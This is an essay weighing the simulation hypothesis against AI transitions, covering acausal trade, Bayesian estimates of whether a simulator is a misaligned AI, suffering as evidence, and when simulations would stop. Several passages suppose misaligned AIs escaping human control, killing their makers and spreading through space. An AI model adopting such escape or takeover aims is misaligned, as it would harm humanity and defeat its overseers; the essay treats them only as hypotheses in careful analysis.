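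The AI researcher Andrew Critch has made the most detailed case for reasoning about other civilisations rather than simulating them, in *acausal normalcy*. Acausal trade is usually described as two civilisations reaching a deal by simulating each other, which leads to the same endless nesting as in Tallinn's search. Critch thinks this description is wrong. Each side can instead write an argument about the other, and an argument can refer to itself without going on forever.

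Critch's example is a result in logic called Payor's Lemma. Write □x for "x is provable". The lemma is that if we can prove □(□x → x) → x, then we can prove x. The proof takes six lines:

1. If x is true, then □x → x is true, because anything implies a true statement.
2. So if x is provable, □x → x is provable as well. In symbols, □x → □(□x → x).
3. We started with □(□x → x) → x.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give □x → x.
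5. We have now proved line 4, so it is provable: □(□x → x).
6. Lines 3 and 5 together give x.

Let x be the statement that both civilisations keep a bargain. Suppose each keeps it whenever it can prove that a proof of x would lead to x. That rule gives line 3, and the remaining lines show that both keep the bargain. Neither has to simulate the other, and the reasoning stops after six lines.

The proof requires each side to know that the other follows the rule. We can't work out by logic alone whether a distant civilisation exists, what it wants or how it makes decisions. Critch's argument therefore means that traders don't need simulations to reach an agreement, but they may still want them to find out what kinds of civilisation are likely to exist.

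Critch's partial answer is that dealing with one partner at a time is inefficient. He suggests working out what the "acausal economy" as a whole values and producing that, so that many civilisations reward us at once. Civilisations could also agree on norms and refuse to trade with any that break them. He thinks moral philosophers already do something like this when they ask what any reflective being should accept.

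Critch thinks the norms most likely to be widespread are about respecting boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, fences, firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Civilisations with very different goals can all understand such a norm, so each can guess that others might accept it without simulating them in detail. Critch warns that AIs wouldn't automatically discover or obey these norms.

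One commenter replied that most civilisations may have built misaligned AIs by accident, so these AIs may make up most of the acausal economy. It is hard to know what norms they would accept. The commenter also asked why civilisations wouldn't merge their goals into one. Critch answered that merging leaves each side vulnerable. They would have to decide whether to add or multiply their preferences, and one side might have exaggerated its own beforehand to get a larger share.

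Another commenter on *acausal normalcy* thinks there is one best compromise between all the values in the universe, and that our own values should affect our actions only slightly, since we are one sample among many. Someone who believed this would have a strong reason to learn how values are distributed, and could learn this by simulating many civilisations.

Critch's critics don't claim that traders would get most of their information from simulations. One accepts that abstract reasoning may provide most of it, but expects its returns to diminish, so that a trader would eventually learn more from some simulations than from further thought. The same critic notes that a simulator could avoid endless nesting by inserting a result it has already computed elsewhere when a simulated civilisation runs its own simulation. This seems about right. Critch gives good reasons to think that simulation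 isn't the main mechanism of acausal trade, but a superintelligence could run many simulations with only a tiny fraction of its resources.

Lermen heard the best version of the prediction argument from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who suggested that superintelligences might simulate civilisations to learn each other's preferences, though he thought this unlikely.

### Whether the models would contain anybody

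Even if a superintelligence does decide to model other civilisations, its models might contain no conscious people. *What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (2024) describes a very simple example, in which each alien civilisation is an agent based on a language model. In one run, a militaristic civilisation launched a war of annihilation against another. This shows something about how conflicts might go if a civilisation is militaristic, but not how often evolution and history produce such civilisations. A superintelligence would need a better model to estimate that, though perhaps it still wouldn't need to simulate eight billion minds.

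The computing a simulation needs depends heavily on its level of detail. Turchin and colleagues estimate that simulating a single human mind takes 10¹⁵ to 10²⁰ operations per second, and that simulating every atom in the observable universe takes more than 10⁸⁰. A commenter on *Our Reality* thinks that around 10¹², or perhaps 10¹⁴, might be enough to capture a person's decisions. If a full mind takes 10²⁰, the top of Turchin's range, a simulator could run 100 million histories with 10¹²-operation minds using the same computing as one history with full minds.

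*Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* points out that a convincing world requires computing an adequate environment as well as a large number of virtual brains. Bostrom suggests filling in detail only when someone looks, which would reduce the computing needed for the environment.

Some commenters on *Our Reality* think our physics counts against the idea that we are simulated. Video games have complicated rules that are easy to compute, and players soon notice the shortcuts. Our world seems to have simple laws that are extremely hard to compute, and physicists haven't found any shortcuts. If simulators ran far more crude simulations than detailed ones, we should expect to live in about the crudest world that could contain minds without their noticing it was simulated. Another commenter replied that the program could work out missing details afterwards and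 edit our memories of any inconsistency. That is possible, but a simulation that can hide every shortcut gives us no evidence that it exists either.

We can't be living in a simulation that contains no conscious people, however well it predicts. Suppose there are 10,000 simulated civilisations for every real one, but only one in 100,000 of the simulations contains conscious people. Then there is one simulated civilisation with conscious people for every ten real ones, so our chance of being simulated is about 9%. This objection is more serious than the possibility that AIs never meet, because we would probably be real even if the simulators had an excellent reason to study us.

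One reply is that the computation itself may produce consciousness. A program that predicts how a researcher will react to an argument has to represent her beliefs, doubts and memory of earlier arguments, and perhaps anything that does this well enough has experiences. This reply is most convincing if the simulator needs to know what particular people would decide. If it needs only the proportion of species that build hostile AIs, it may be able to ignore individuals, as economists often do when they forecast inflation.

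The other reply is that simulators may differ. A commenter on Miller and Turchin's letter suggests that wasteful simulations, which compute every step in detail, may contain most human experience. If 999 out of 1,000 superintelligences use efficient models with nobody in them and one runs ten million full histories, the average is still 10,000 full histories per superintelligence. Simulated people would be rare only if nearly every superintelligence avoided conscious simulations, including those with resources to spare and no interest in saving them. Competition might wipe out the most wasteful ones, but an AI that had already secured its part of the universe could stay wasteful for a very long time.

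## What being simulated would say about how AI transitions end

Suppose we are in one of these simulations. We would need a separate premise for each step to infer that a misaligned AI runs it, then that most AI transitions go badly, and then that ours will too. Most of these premises are guesses. (An AI transition is the period in which a civilisation goes from having no transformative AI to being shaped mainly by it.) The steps need separate premises because the first claim is about the simulator, the second is about civilisations in general, and the third is about us.

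### Somebody left a successor

If we are simulated and the simulator grew out of a civilisation, then at least one civilisation left a successor with enormous computing power, so not every transition ends in lasting ruin. This is about the firmest conclusion available, and it holds even if our simulator is itself simulated, since the chain presumably ends at a civilisation that nobody simulated. Turchin and colleagues mention simulations that have no host and arise by chance from natural processes, but consider the idea too speculative to give it a probability.

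Even if we are simulated, almost all AI transitions may end in ruin. Suppose only one civilisation in a million leaves a successor, and that successor runs a billion simulated histories. There would then be a thousand simulated civilisations for every original one, so we would almost certainly be simulated, even though 999,999 transitions in a million end in ruin.

Being simulated might still be evidence that ruin is less common. If half of all civilisations in a universe leave a successor, and each successor runs a thousand histories, there are 500 simulated civilisations for every original. In a second universe, where only one in a thousand civilisations leaves such a successor, there is one for every original. If we count only people in our position, the chance of being simulated is 99.8% in the first universe and 50% in the second. Under SSA, learning that we are simulated therefore favours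 the first universe by only about 2 to 1. Under SIA, which also takes into account how many simulated people there are, it favours the first by 500 to 1.

Neither figure measures how the successors treated the people who built them, since a successor may be a flourishing civilisation or an AI that killed one.

### When the AI outlives its makers

Bostrom summarises his first alternative as the claim that the human species will very probably go extinct before it becomes posthuman. Extinction matters to the argument only because it explains why there might be few simulations. The alternative is usually taken to cover every way humanity might die out, and an AI that killed everyone would make it literally true, but if that AI kept its makers' computers, it could still run many simulations. For the purposes of the argument, that civilisation reached maturity, even though the species that started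 it did not.

The difference can be large. Suppose that out of 1,000 civilisations, 10 build an aligned AI, 900 build an AI that kills them and then spreads through space, and 90 destroy themselves some other way, leaving nothing behind. Someone who counts every extinction under the first alternative will think that 1% of civilisations mature, when the relevant figure is 91%. If one in a hundred of those that mature runs a million histories, there are 9,100 simulated civilisations for every original, rather than 100.

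Worrying about AI can be a reason to take the simulation hypothesis more seriously, as some people conclude, but that depends on what the worrier would otherwise have expected. If they would have expected a friendly superintelligence instead of a hostile one, there is a possible simulator either way, so the worry doesn't affect how likely the hypothesis is unless one kind would run more simulations than the other. If they would have expected no superintelligence at all, the worry implies more possible simulators.

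An AI takeover could still fit the first alternative. An AI might be able to release a deadly virus but unable to keep power stations and chip factories running afterwards, so it would stop working soon after humans died out. A takeover could also fit the second alternative, if the AI survived but had no interest in simulating anyone. This might be true of most misaligned AIs, since an interest in human history seems like something we would have to teach them. However, an AI with no curiosity about us could still run simulations to predict its rivals.

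Bostrom says that if we discovered hazards that destroy practically every advanced civilisation, the first alternative would become more probable and the other two less probable. By the same reasoning, this applies only to hazards that leave nothing able to run a simulation. A proof that superintelligence always escapes its makers' control would not be evidence of this kind, because the superintelligence could still run simulations.

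Even if everything on Earth perished, including our AIs, others might simulate us. Turchin and colleagues imagine aliens who arrive long after our extinction, find our DNA and recreate us. But they add that if we are typical and our extinction is inevitable, its cause must be universal and would probably destroy the aliens too. Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, objects that estimates of the risks to our civilisation do not carry over to every possible civilisation. Facal is right about estimates that rest on particular features of our politics or technology. Estimates of a danger that comes from the nature of intelligence itself would carry over much better, and some people think misaligned AI is such a danger.

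### Working out who the simulator is

Suppose half of the AIs that survive a transition are misaligned, and a misaligned AI runs ten times as many simulations of histories like ours as an aligned one. Misaligned AIs then run ten of every eleven such simulations, so a simulated person should be about 91% confident that the simulator is misaligned. If aligned AIs run ten times as many instead, that confidence should be about 9%.

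More generally, let *p* be the share of surviving AIs that are misaligned, and let *r* be the number of these simulations that a misaligned AI runs for each one an aligned AI runs. By Bayes' rule, the chance that our simulator is misaligned is *pr*/(*pr* + 1 − *p*).

| Share of surviving AIs that are misaligned | Misaligned AIs run a tenth as many | Both run equally many | Misaligned AIs run ten times as many |
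|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 90% | 47% | 90% | 99% |

The relative rate matters as much as the share of AIs that are misaligned, and nobody has measured either. The table also shows why it is so hard to infer that share from what we know about our simulator. Even if we learned that our simulator was about as likely to be misaligned as not, the share could be 10% or 90%, depending on the relative rate.

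It is unclear whether a misaligned or an aligned AI would run more simulations. A misaligned AI has no moral objection to creating people who suffer, but it also has reason to use as few resources as possible on anything except its own goal. An aligned AI may have moral objections, but it may also have extra reasons to simulate. A comment on *Our Reality* lists three. The AI might follow a moral theory on which existence is generally good despite moments of suffering. It might replay human history to resurrect the dead, and make up for their brief suffering with an endless happy life. Or it might run numerous simulations in which intense suffering soon ends, so that anyone suffering intensely is probably in one of them.

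That last project would work only if its simulations outnumbered everyone else's. Turchin and colleagues suggest that if a mind's weight depends on the energy its computation uses, an AI might run its simulations inefficiently so that most human experience took place under its care rather than a cruel AI's. They call both the feasibility and the desirability of such schemes questionable. A few AIs that attempted them could still outweigh many that abstained, because the calculation uses the average number of histories simulated by each kind of AI. If nine in ten aligned AIs refuse to simulate anybody and the tenth runs a hundred times as many histories as a misaligned AI does, aligned AIs still run ten times as many on average.

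Bostrom sees no way to estimate how similar the simulators are to us, except perhaps by speculating about their motives. In 2019, Turchin and colleagues thought that superintelligent AIs were the most probable hosts, but that we might not be able to guess the exact type. Six years later, Turchin co-wrote a post whose title specifies a paperclip maximizer. The earlier caution seems better justified, because the later post gives good reasons why a paperclip maximizer would run simulations but doesn't estimate how many an aligned AI would run.

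### From the simulator to the odds of alignment

A commenter on *Our Reality* pointed out that an expanding aligned AI would want the same information as a paperclip maximizer, and did not think the argument should change anyone's estimate of how often alignment succeeds. Even if the paperclip-maximizer thesis is right about why we are being simulated, it also shouldn't much change estimates of how many AIs expand, since the simulator presumably runs the simulations because it doesn't know.

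If aligned and misaligned AIs each run the same number of simulations, as in the middle column of the table, the total is the same whether 10% or 90% of AIs are misaligned. Being simulated is equally likely in both cases, so it is no evidence about which is true.

If misaligned AIs run ten times as many simulations as aligned ones, a universe where 90% of AIs are misaligned contains about 4.8 times as many simulations as one where 10% are, so SIA favours it by 4.8 to 1. If aligned AIs run ten times as many instead, SIA favours the universe where 10% are misaligned by the same factor. Under SSA, counting only people in our position, neither assumption changes the odds between the two universes much as long as simulated people greatly outnumber original ones in both, because we would almost certainly be simulated in either.

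The reasoning can also be circular. The first premise of *Our Reality* is that humans are likely to create a paperclip maximizer, and the second is that we are fairly typical. Someone who accepts the conclusion on these grounds can't then use it as evidence that misalignment is common, because the premises already imply that.

### Suffering

*Our Reality* offers more direct evidence about the simulator's character. Pandemics and genocides run their course without any safeguards to stop them. Many people would think it wrong to put conscious beings through this for the sake of history or entertainment, but a paperclip maximizer would be indifferent to their suffering.

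Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let’s Hope We’re Not Living in a Simulation*, also infers the simulators' character from the state of the world, though he puts the chance that we are simulated at only 0.1% to 1%. He thinks the simulators more likely prefer not to prevent our suffering than are unable to, because anyone able to build a world should be able to adjust it. They could, for example, have given Hitler a heart attack without anyone thinking it was a miracle. But an AI with the wrong goals is only one possible uncaring simulator. His examples are an adolescent who enjoys our wars, an artist with a cruel vision, and a scientist who thinks our suffering matters no more than a lab animal's.

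Facal concludes instead that suffering makes it less likely that we are simulated at all. Humans have extended moral concern to more and more beings, and Facal infers that advanced simulators would most probably regard simulated people as moral subjects. They would then be reluctant to design a world with suffering like ours. If nobody designed the world, its suffering needs less explanation. For example, geology accounts for the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, which killed around 12,000 people, without anyone having chosen it.

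Facal's argument is most convincing when applied to simulators whose morals developed roughly as ours did, and much weaker for an AI that never acquired its makers' concern for others. Turchin and colleagues describe the result as counter-selection, meaning that if benevolent AIs refuse to run simulations like ours, the remaining simulators are mostly indifferent or evil.

Both conclusions can be right at once. Suppose that, for every original civilisation, we at first expected ten simulated ones run by benevolent AIs and ten run by indifferent AIs. After accounting for suffering, we decide that benevolent AIs would run only two of their ten with as much pain as our world.

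| | Before considering suffering | After considering suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Original civilisations | 1 | 1 |
| Simulated by benevolent AIs | 10 | 2 |
| Simulated by indifferent AIs | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that we are simulated | 95% | 92% |
| Chance that the simulator is indifferent, if we are simulated | 50% | 83% |

We become slightly less confident that we are simulated and much more confident that any simulator is indifferent. In a similar example from Turchin and colleagues, the chance of being simulated falls only from 99.999% to 99.9%, even though about 99% of the simulations disappear. If there were only twenty simulated civilisations per original to begin with, losing 99% of them would reduce the chance from 95% to 17%, and Facal's conclusion would be the important one.

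This evidence is easy to count twice. The relative rate in the earlier table was for histories *like ours*, which include suffering. If we already allowed for aligned AIs' scruples about simulating suffering when we guessed that rate, the suffering we see shouldn't shift the answer again.

A bigger problem is that an indifferent simulator could still be aligned. An aligned AI has the values of its makers, and those values may not include concern for us. Many people who would never experiment on another human accept experiments on mice. If aliens who felt that way about other species solved the alignment problem perfectly, their AI could run painful simulations of humans without violating its values.

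Simulators might care about us and still run the simulation. A commenter on *Our Reality* imagines a world where intelligence evolved much further than ours before anyone invented technology, and where creatures as clever as humans live and die like mosquitoes, by the trillion every day. The most intelligent species fears a still greater power, so it simulates weaker beings to see how they treat those weaker than themselves. It hopes the greater power will suspect that it is being tested in the same way. To this species, tens of billions of human lives, many of them hard, would seem a small sacrifice, particularly if each person got a long and happy afterlife. The story is far-fetched, but it is quite ordinary to suppose that a simulator would weigh harms against benefits.

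Much of the suffering could also be fake. A critic told the commenter who thinks the simulators want to solve philosophy that this would make the simulators cruel, and the commenter replied that many apparent people might not be conscious. The critic, who was in chronic pain, was as sure of that pain as of being conscious. The commenter apologized but pointed out that nobody else could take this at face value. Like Scott Alexander's position in life, the pain is evidence only for the person who has it.

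How much a person can infer may depend on when they ask. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a benevolent AI could switch off experience whenever pain became too intense and leave false memories of the pain. Someone in agony now can rule out such a simulator, even though someone who only remembers agony can't. Similarly, long-lasting severe pain is evidence against an AI that designs its simulations to cut such pain short. Neither observation helps distinguish a misaligned AI from an aligned but uncaring one.

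### Recklessness

*Our Reality* also offers our own behaviour as evidence. Miller and Turchin think humanity shows a "peculiar stupidity" in racing to build a paperclip maximizer. They explain this by suggesting that the simulator prefers to study reckless species because the AIs such species build are so varied. Most simulated people would then belong to a reckless species.

We have never seen another technological species, so we don't know whether we are unusually reckless. Competition alone could explain the race to build AI. If two companies each fear that the other will get there first, both may hurry even though both would prefer to go slowly, and we have no reason to think this happens only to humans.

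The explanation also conflicts with the premise that we are typical. If 90% of original species are as reckless as we are, our recklessness can raise the odds that we are simulated by a factor of at most 1.11, even if every simulated species is reckless. For the factor to reach 10, no more than a tenth of original species can be reckless. But then we are not typical, and Miller and Turchin have less reason to think that most species build paperclip maximizers.

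Even if recklessness showed that we are simulated, it wouldn't show that the simulator is misaligned. An aligned AI that worried about meeting hostile rivals would have just as much reason to study the species that create them. Miller and Turchin's explanation depends on how varied the *simulated* AIs are, and that variety is the same whoever runs the simulations.

### Why simulated histories are a biased sample

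Even if we knew what fraction of simulated histories ended with a misaligned AI, we wouldn't know how often this happens to original civilisations, because the simulator runs some histories far more often than others. Like the poker program, the simulator learns little from replaying a case whose result it can already predict.

Imagine 1,000 original civilisations. In 800 of them, people are so cautious that the transition has only a 1% chance of producing a misaligned AI. In the other 200, the outcome is uncertain. A simulator models the same range of civilisations, running each cautious one once and each uncertain one twenty times.

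| Type of civilisation | Originals | Originals that end with a misaligned AI | Simulated histories | Simulated histories that end with a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 800 | 8 | 800 | 8 |
| Uncertain | 200 | 100 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 108 (11%) | 4,800 | 2,008 (42%) |

Misaligned AI is almost four times as common in the simulations as among the originals. If 800 reckless civilisations that fail 99% of the time replace the 800 cautious ones, the true rate of misaligned AI is 89%, but the rate in the simulations is only 58%. The reruns bring the simulated rate closer to one half in both cases, so fairly similar simulated histories could come from universes where alignment nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

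The simulator can easily correct for this. It ran each uncertain civilisation twenty times, so it gives each of those histories a weight of one twentieth. The people inside can't make the same correction because they don't know how many times the simulator ran their civilisation.

Simulators with other purposes would bias the sample of outcomes in other ways. A simulator that wanted to know what misaligned AIs value would look for histories that produce them, and might run very few others. Turchin and colleagues expect a simulation designed to study catastrophes to begin from conditions that make one highly probable, such as a nuclear arms race between two great powers. Many civilisations in its records would die out because of those starting conditions, even if such catastrophes were otherwise rare.

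The commenter who made the comparison with poker thinks that heavy sampling of uncertain cases would have visible effects. Important events would seem to depend on coincidences with roughly even odds more often than unimportant events do. The commenter joked about this after a bullet narrowly missed Donald Trump. This is a real prediction, but it is hard to test because historians search the causes of a war for moments when it might have been avoided, and they don't study trivial events, such as the opening of a shoe shop, in the same way. A fair comparison would require studying many trivial events just as closely.

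### What this implies about our own transition

The simulator's history is most informative about our own future in an ancestor simulation, where the simulator is re-creating its own past. If that simulator is an AI that escaped human control, its escape is evidence that we will lose control of ours too, although our version might end differently if the simulator is varying the conditions to see what else could have happened. In an exploratory simulation, the simulator comes from some other species, so its history is evidence about ours only to the extent that the two species are alike.

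What we know about ourselves is usually a better guide. Suppose we knew that we were one of the uncertain civilisations in the table. Our chance of building a misaligned AI would then be 50%, whether we were original or simulated and however many simulations there were, provided that the simulator models our choices accurately, doesn't interfere, and lets the history reach its end.

Whether we are simulated would matter if we had no idea which type of civilisation we were. An original civilisation in that position should put its chance of failure at 11% and a simulated one at 42%, so someone who thought the two equally likely would say about 26%. In practice we are somewhere between knowing our type and having no idea, because we know a good deal about our companies, governments and methods of training AI, but not how their record compares with that of other civilisations.

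Reruns that begin partway through history complicate this further. If a simulator restarts from the same morning twenty times and gets a misaligned AI in ten of the runs, everyone alive that morning has ten futures with a misaligned AI and ten without. Their transition has no single ending, though they can still ask what proportion of their futures go well.

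## When such a simulation would stop, and what could be noticed before then

Simulators can end a simulation as soon as they have learned what they wanted to know. People inside a simulation of an AI transition should therefore expect it to stop near the transition. The exact time depends on what the simulators are trying to find out and how much computing power they can spare.

### Proposed stopping points

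In *Our Reality*, Miller and Turchin predict that the simulation will end or restart after humanity loses control to a superintelligence or does something that rules out ever building one. It might also end once people guarantee that they will build only a certain type of AI. In each case, the simulator would have learned what it wanted to know. Successful alignment would not prevent a shutdown, and one commenter who found the argument convincing began to worry about this.

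If a training run settles an AI's character and the simulator can read that character directly, the simulation could end while engineers were still testing the model, before anyone in the simulation knew what its character was.

Turchin and colleagues expect a simulation like this to stop shortly after superintelligence arrives, or after an earlier catastrophe. If it exists to study how civilisations fail, a nuclear war with no recovery would complete the study. They add that the simulator might have a threshold we can't guess, such as self-replicating nanotechnology or a very large population.

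The main reason given for expecting a simulation to stop when superintelligence appears is the computing power the superintelligence would use. Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, points out that every computation inside a simulation ultimately runs on the bottom-level simulator's computers. A new superintelligence would probably have the same reasons to run simulations as its simulator had. Suppose the simulator runs 1,000 histories, the AI in each one runs 1,000 more, and so on. The simulator has to compute a million histories at the second level and a billion at the third. If it stops each history when the first AI appears, it has to compute only the original 1,000. It also avoids the risk that a simulated superintelligence will find a way to affect the world outside.

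A simulator may also have reasons to continue. Turchin and colleagues accept that a simulation that ends before the AI starts improving itself would miss the most interesting data. A simulator that wants to know how an AI treats its makers, or whether it keeps agreements, may need to watch it for some time. Bostrom suggests that simulators could limit the computing without stopping everything, either by preventing a civilisation from using too much or by ending the civilisation without ending the individuals in it. Turchin and colleagues even imagine a benevolent AI merging with its simulator.

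Greene objects that changing a simulation may make it useless for research. This is a good reason not to interfere before the AI exists. Once the simulator has its answer, though, it can move people elsewhere without ruining the research. Whether it would do so depends on its values, and Greene compares the hope of paradise after termination to "speculative theology".

The length of the simulation so far is a much weaker guide to when it will stop. Turchin and colleagues apply doomsday reasoning, which treats the present as a random moment in the simulation's total duration. If the simulation began in 1900, it has an even chance of ending within the next 126 years, but only about a 4% chance of ending in the next five. A confident prediction that it will stop at the transition therefore depends almost entirely on guesses about the simulator's purpose and resources.

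People inside the simulation would normally not notice it stopping. A possible exception is a slow shutdown, in which some parts of the computer keep running for a few milliseconds after others. Turchin and colleagues suggest that this could last years for the people inside, and that the stars might disappear first. For three milliseconds outside to last a year inside, the simulation would have to run about ten billion times faster than the outside world.

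### What surviving the transition would show

Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that we are in a simulation of this kind, and a 90% chance that such a simulation would stop at the transition. The transition then happens and we are still here. The chance of our still being here was 10% if we were simulated and 100% if we weren't, so the Bayes factor is ten against simulation. Our credence that we are simulated falls from 50% to about 9%.

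| Credence before the transition | If half of such simulations stop there | If 90% stop there | If 99% stop there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 99% | 98% | 91% | 50% |

Someone who began almost certain of being simulated would still think it likely in most cases.

The calculation leaves out the danger that the transition itself kills everyone, but including it need not change the result. If half of all transitions kill everyone, unsimulated people have a 50% chance of surviving. Simulated people must also avoid being switched off, which lowers their chance to 5%, so the ratio is still one to ten.

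Nobody observes that their simulation has been stopped. *Observer selection effects* warns more generally that our probability estimates will be biased for events that correlate with humanity's existence. This might seem to mean that survival can't be evidence, because only survivors are around to consider it.

Surviving the transition can be evidence that we are not simulated, even though only survivors can observe it. Imagine 1,000 real civilisations and 1,000 simulated ones, of which 900 stop at the transition. Of the 1,100 that remain, 100 are simulated, so the simulated share falls from 50% to about 9%. The selection effect means only that nobody can observe the opposite result. In this example, we had a 45% chance before the transition of being simulated and about to stop, in which case nobody would have been left to learn that the prediction was right.

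The selection effect is a bigger problem if we don't know whether anyone runs simulations. Suppose we give equal odds to two worlds. The first has no simulations, and the second has 1,000 simulated histories for every original, 100 of which continue past the transition. A woman who lives through the transition can reason that she had about a one in ten chance of surviving it in the second world, so her credence in being simulated falls from almost 50% to 9%.

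Her daughter, born afterwards, uses SSA with a reference class of people who live after the transition. Everyone in that class has the same evidence in both worlds, so the daughter's credence is just under 50%. The two women disagree even though they know the same history. Under SIA, both would be about 98% confident that they were simulated, compared with 99.8% for people before the transition. The mother's reasoning seems better, because she could have written down her prediction in advance and then checked it.

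The test is useful only if believers choose the stopping point beforehand. If Jensen Huang was right in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, we are not in a simulation designed to stop at AGI, because it would already have ended. A believer could reply that the simulator is waiting for superintelligence, or for the superintelligence's first simulations. That may be right, but a believer who spreads the chance of stopping over several later points must lower the 90% chance assigned to stopping at AGI, which makes surviving AGI weaker evidence that we are not simulated.

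Later events could also raise our credence again. Greene quotes Bostrom's view that if we were about to switch on our own ancestor simulations, this would be very strong evidence that we are in one ourselves. Thomas disputes the common view that finding that many simulations are being run makes it more likely that we are simulated.

### Coincidences at turning points

Some people think there are signs to look for before the transition, such as coincidences that a simulator might produce by rerunning uncertain moments.

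LIMBO, a satirical 2026 forum post about a made-up research group, turns this into a list of predictions. We should be close to whatever the simulator is studying, at a time when an answer seems imminent but rarely arrives. Whenever the uncertainty starts to shrink, something should happen to restore it. The group's evidence includes a hurricane that shut down the mines supplying most of the world's high-purity quartz, which chipmakers need, and an attempted coup by the president of South Korea. The group concludes that it has a moral duty to keep the probability of doom close to 50%, so that the simulator doesn't lose interest.

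The joke is a good criticism of the real argument. Almost any surprising event can go on the group's list, and the group keeps no list of weeks when nothing restored the uncertainty. Surprises are also common. *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* starts from the rule of thumb that an ordinary person experiences a "miracle" about once a month. Eight billion people would then experience about eight billion miracles a month, enough to fill the news entirely with extreme outliers even if we are not simulated.

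But a more precise version of the prediction could fail. Suppose governments have a 10% chance of signing a treaty that would make the future of AI hard to predict, and that the outcome is nearly certain without it. Rerunning the negotiations doesn't change the odds, so governments sign in 10 out of 100 runs. But the simulator then continues each of those 10 histories 20 times and each of the other 90 only once. The treaty is part of 200 of the 290 resulting histories, so about 69% of the people who live later will remember an event that had a 10% chance of happening.

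If simulators do this often, forecasts recorded in advance should look badly wrong, mostly because events that keep the outcome of AI uncertain happen more often than forecasters expect. If such events happen about as often as good forecasters predict, that is evidence against this kind of simulator. This test is much better than collecting coincidences, but it isn't perfect, because forecasters who learn from a history full of reruns might already have adjusted their estimates.

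### Fast progress and hidden glitches

*Our Reality* also suggests that recent progress in computing, AI and biotechnology looks artificially accelerated, as if the simulator wanted to reach the critical period quickly and with few resources. As with our apparent recklessness, we have no other civilisation to compare ourselves with, so we cannot tell whether this pace is unusual, even though almost everyone has recently underestimated AI progress. Heavy investment and AI's contribution to its own development are ordinary explanations for the speed.

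Artificially speeding up AI progress would also interfere with the study. A species that gets powerful AI twenty years early has twenty fewer years to learn how to control it, and may build a different AI as a result. A simulator could instead save computing power by starting the simulation later. Slow progress would hardly refute the hypothesis, since a believer could say that the simulator wanted an accurate history.

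The post's discussion of physics has the same problem. It counts the world's complexity as evidence for a simulation, because the simulator needs an accurate model, but it also counts the simplicity of physical laws, because simple laws take less computation. Miller and Turchin admit that the second point conflicts with the first. If complexity and simplicity are both supposed to support the hypothesis, neither can be strong evidence for it.

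They think glitches may exist because allowing them saves computing, but the simulator would not let glitches influence the development of AI. A friend who works at OpenAI should therefore be less likely to notice a real glitch, or to accept that it is real, than a friend who works at the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity.

In principle, someone could compare the anomalies reported by AI developers with those reported by everyone else. If developers reported just as many convincing ones, that would count against the prediction. If they reported fewer, that would be weak evidence for it, since people who work with computers may simply be more sceptical. It is also unclear how the simulator would keep the news from spreading, because the charity worker could tell her friend at OpenAI. The simulator would have to make sure that he didn't believe her, though we would expect him not to even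 without any intervention.

Bostrom is very sceptical of people who say they have seen glitches, because hallucination, faulty memory and fraud would produce such reports whether or not we were simulated. Simulators could also prevent glitches, or rerun events from an earlier save point. Turchin and colleagues expect an attentive simulator to remove most bugs in early runs, so they think glitches are more likely in simulations that nobody maintains. We therefore can't use the absence of glitches to distinguish a carefully run simulation from an unsimulated world.

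Physical tests can rule out particular kinds of careless simulation. Turchin and colleagues describe a test of random errors in computer memory, which cosmic radiation can cause. If radiation striking the simulator's hardware caused the errors, moving our computer should make no difference. The error rate fell significantly in a shielded underground bunker, so the errors seem to originate in our world. This is evidence against a simulator whose hardware errors appear in our world, but it hardly affects the hypothesis that a competent superintelligence is simulating us.

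### A world that doesn't look simulated

Lermen argues that the absence of visible signs is evidence that we aren't simulated. Many simulated worlds would have no real history, or their simulator might appear openly, perhaps as a god. Ours has a coherent past going back to the Big Bang, as an unsimulated world would. Only a narrow range of simulations would look like this, so Lermen thinks simulators would need a much stronger reason to run them than to run other simulations of intelligent beings.

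One reply is that any simulation useful for studying AI would have to look like the world we see. According to *Our Reality*, the simulator would want simulated people to have the same beliefs about their world as unsimulated people, because different beliefs might lead them to build a different AI. A commenter on *Are we so good to simulate* adds that minds in obviously unrealistic worlds are irrelevant, since we can see that we aren't among them.

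Suppose we know that there are 1,000 simulated civilisations for every real one, and that 990 of them contain obvious signs of being simulated. Before looking for signs, we should be 99.9% confident that we are simulated. Seeing none leaves ten simulated civilisations and one real one, so our confidence falls to 91%. Lermen is right that the lack of signs is evidence against being simulated. But our final confidence depends on how many realistic simulations there are for each real civilisation, and that number can be high even if simulators mostly run other kinds.

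Lermen's argument is much stronger if we are unsure whether anyone runs simulations. Suppose we give even odds to the world just described and to a world with no simulations. Under SSA with everyone in the reference class, the chance of finding ourselves in a coherent world is 100% if there are no simulations and 11 in 1,001 if there are, so our credence in being simulated falls to about 1%. Under SIA it is 83%, because the number of people in unrealistic worlds doesn't affect the result.

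This evidence also changes which kind of simulation is most likely, because it counts heavily against fantasy worlds and games with visible players but hardly at all against careful research. However, someone who defends the research hypothesis because it predicts a world without signs can't also treat a reported glitch as support for it. A real glitch would show that we were simulated, but it would suggest that the simulator was careless or had some purpose other than research.

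### The danger of finding out

Greene thinks we should be wary of experiments that test whether we are simulated. A team led by the physicist Martin Savage has proposed one, which would look in high-energy cosmic rays for traces of a grid on which a simulator might compute space. Greene compares this to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. We would learn very little from finding no trace, because a better simulation wouldn't leave one. If we did find a trace, the discovery could change our history in a way that made it useless for studying unsimulated civilisations, and the simulator might then end the simulation. Greene notes that physicists would need extreme benefits to justify a collider experiment with even a 0.001% chance of destroying the world.

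Greene thinks philosophical arguments don't carry this risk, because unsimulated people would think of them too. Bostrom agrees that we should probably avoid any experiment that could give a clear answer, but doubts we could design one, since the simulators could fake the result.

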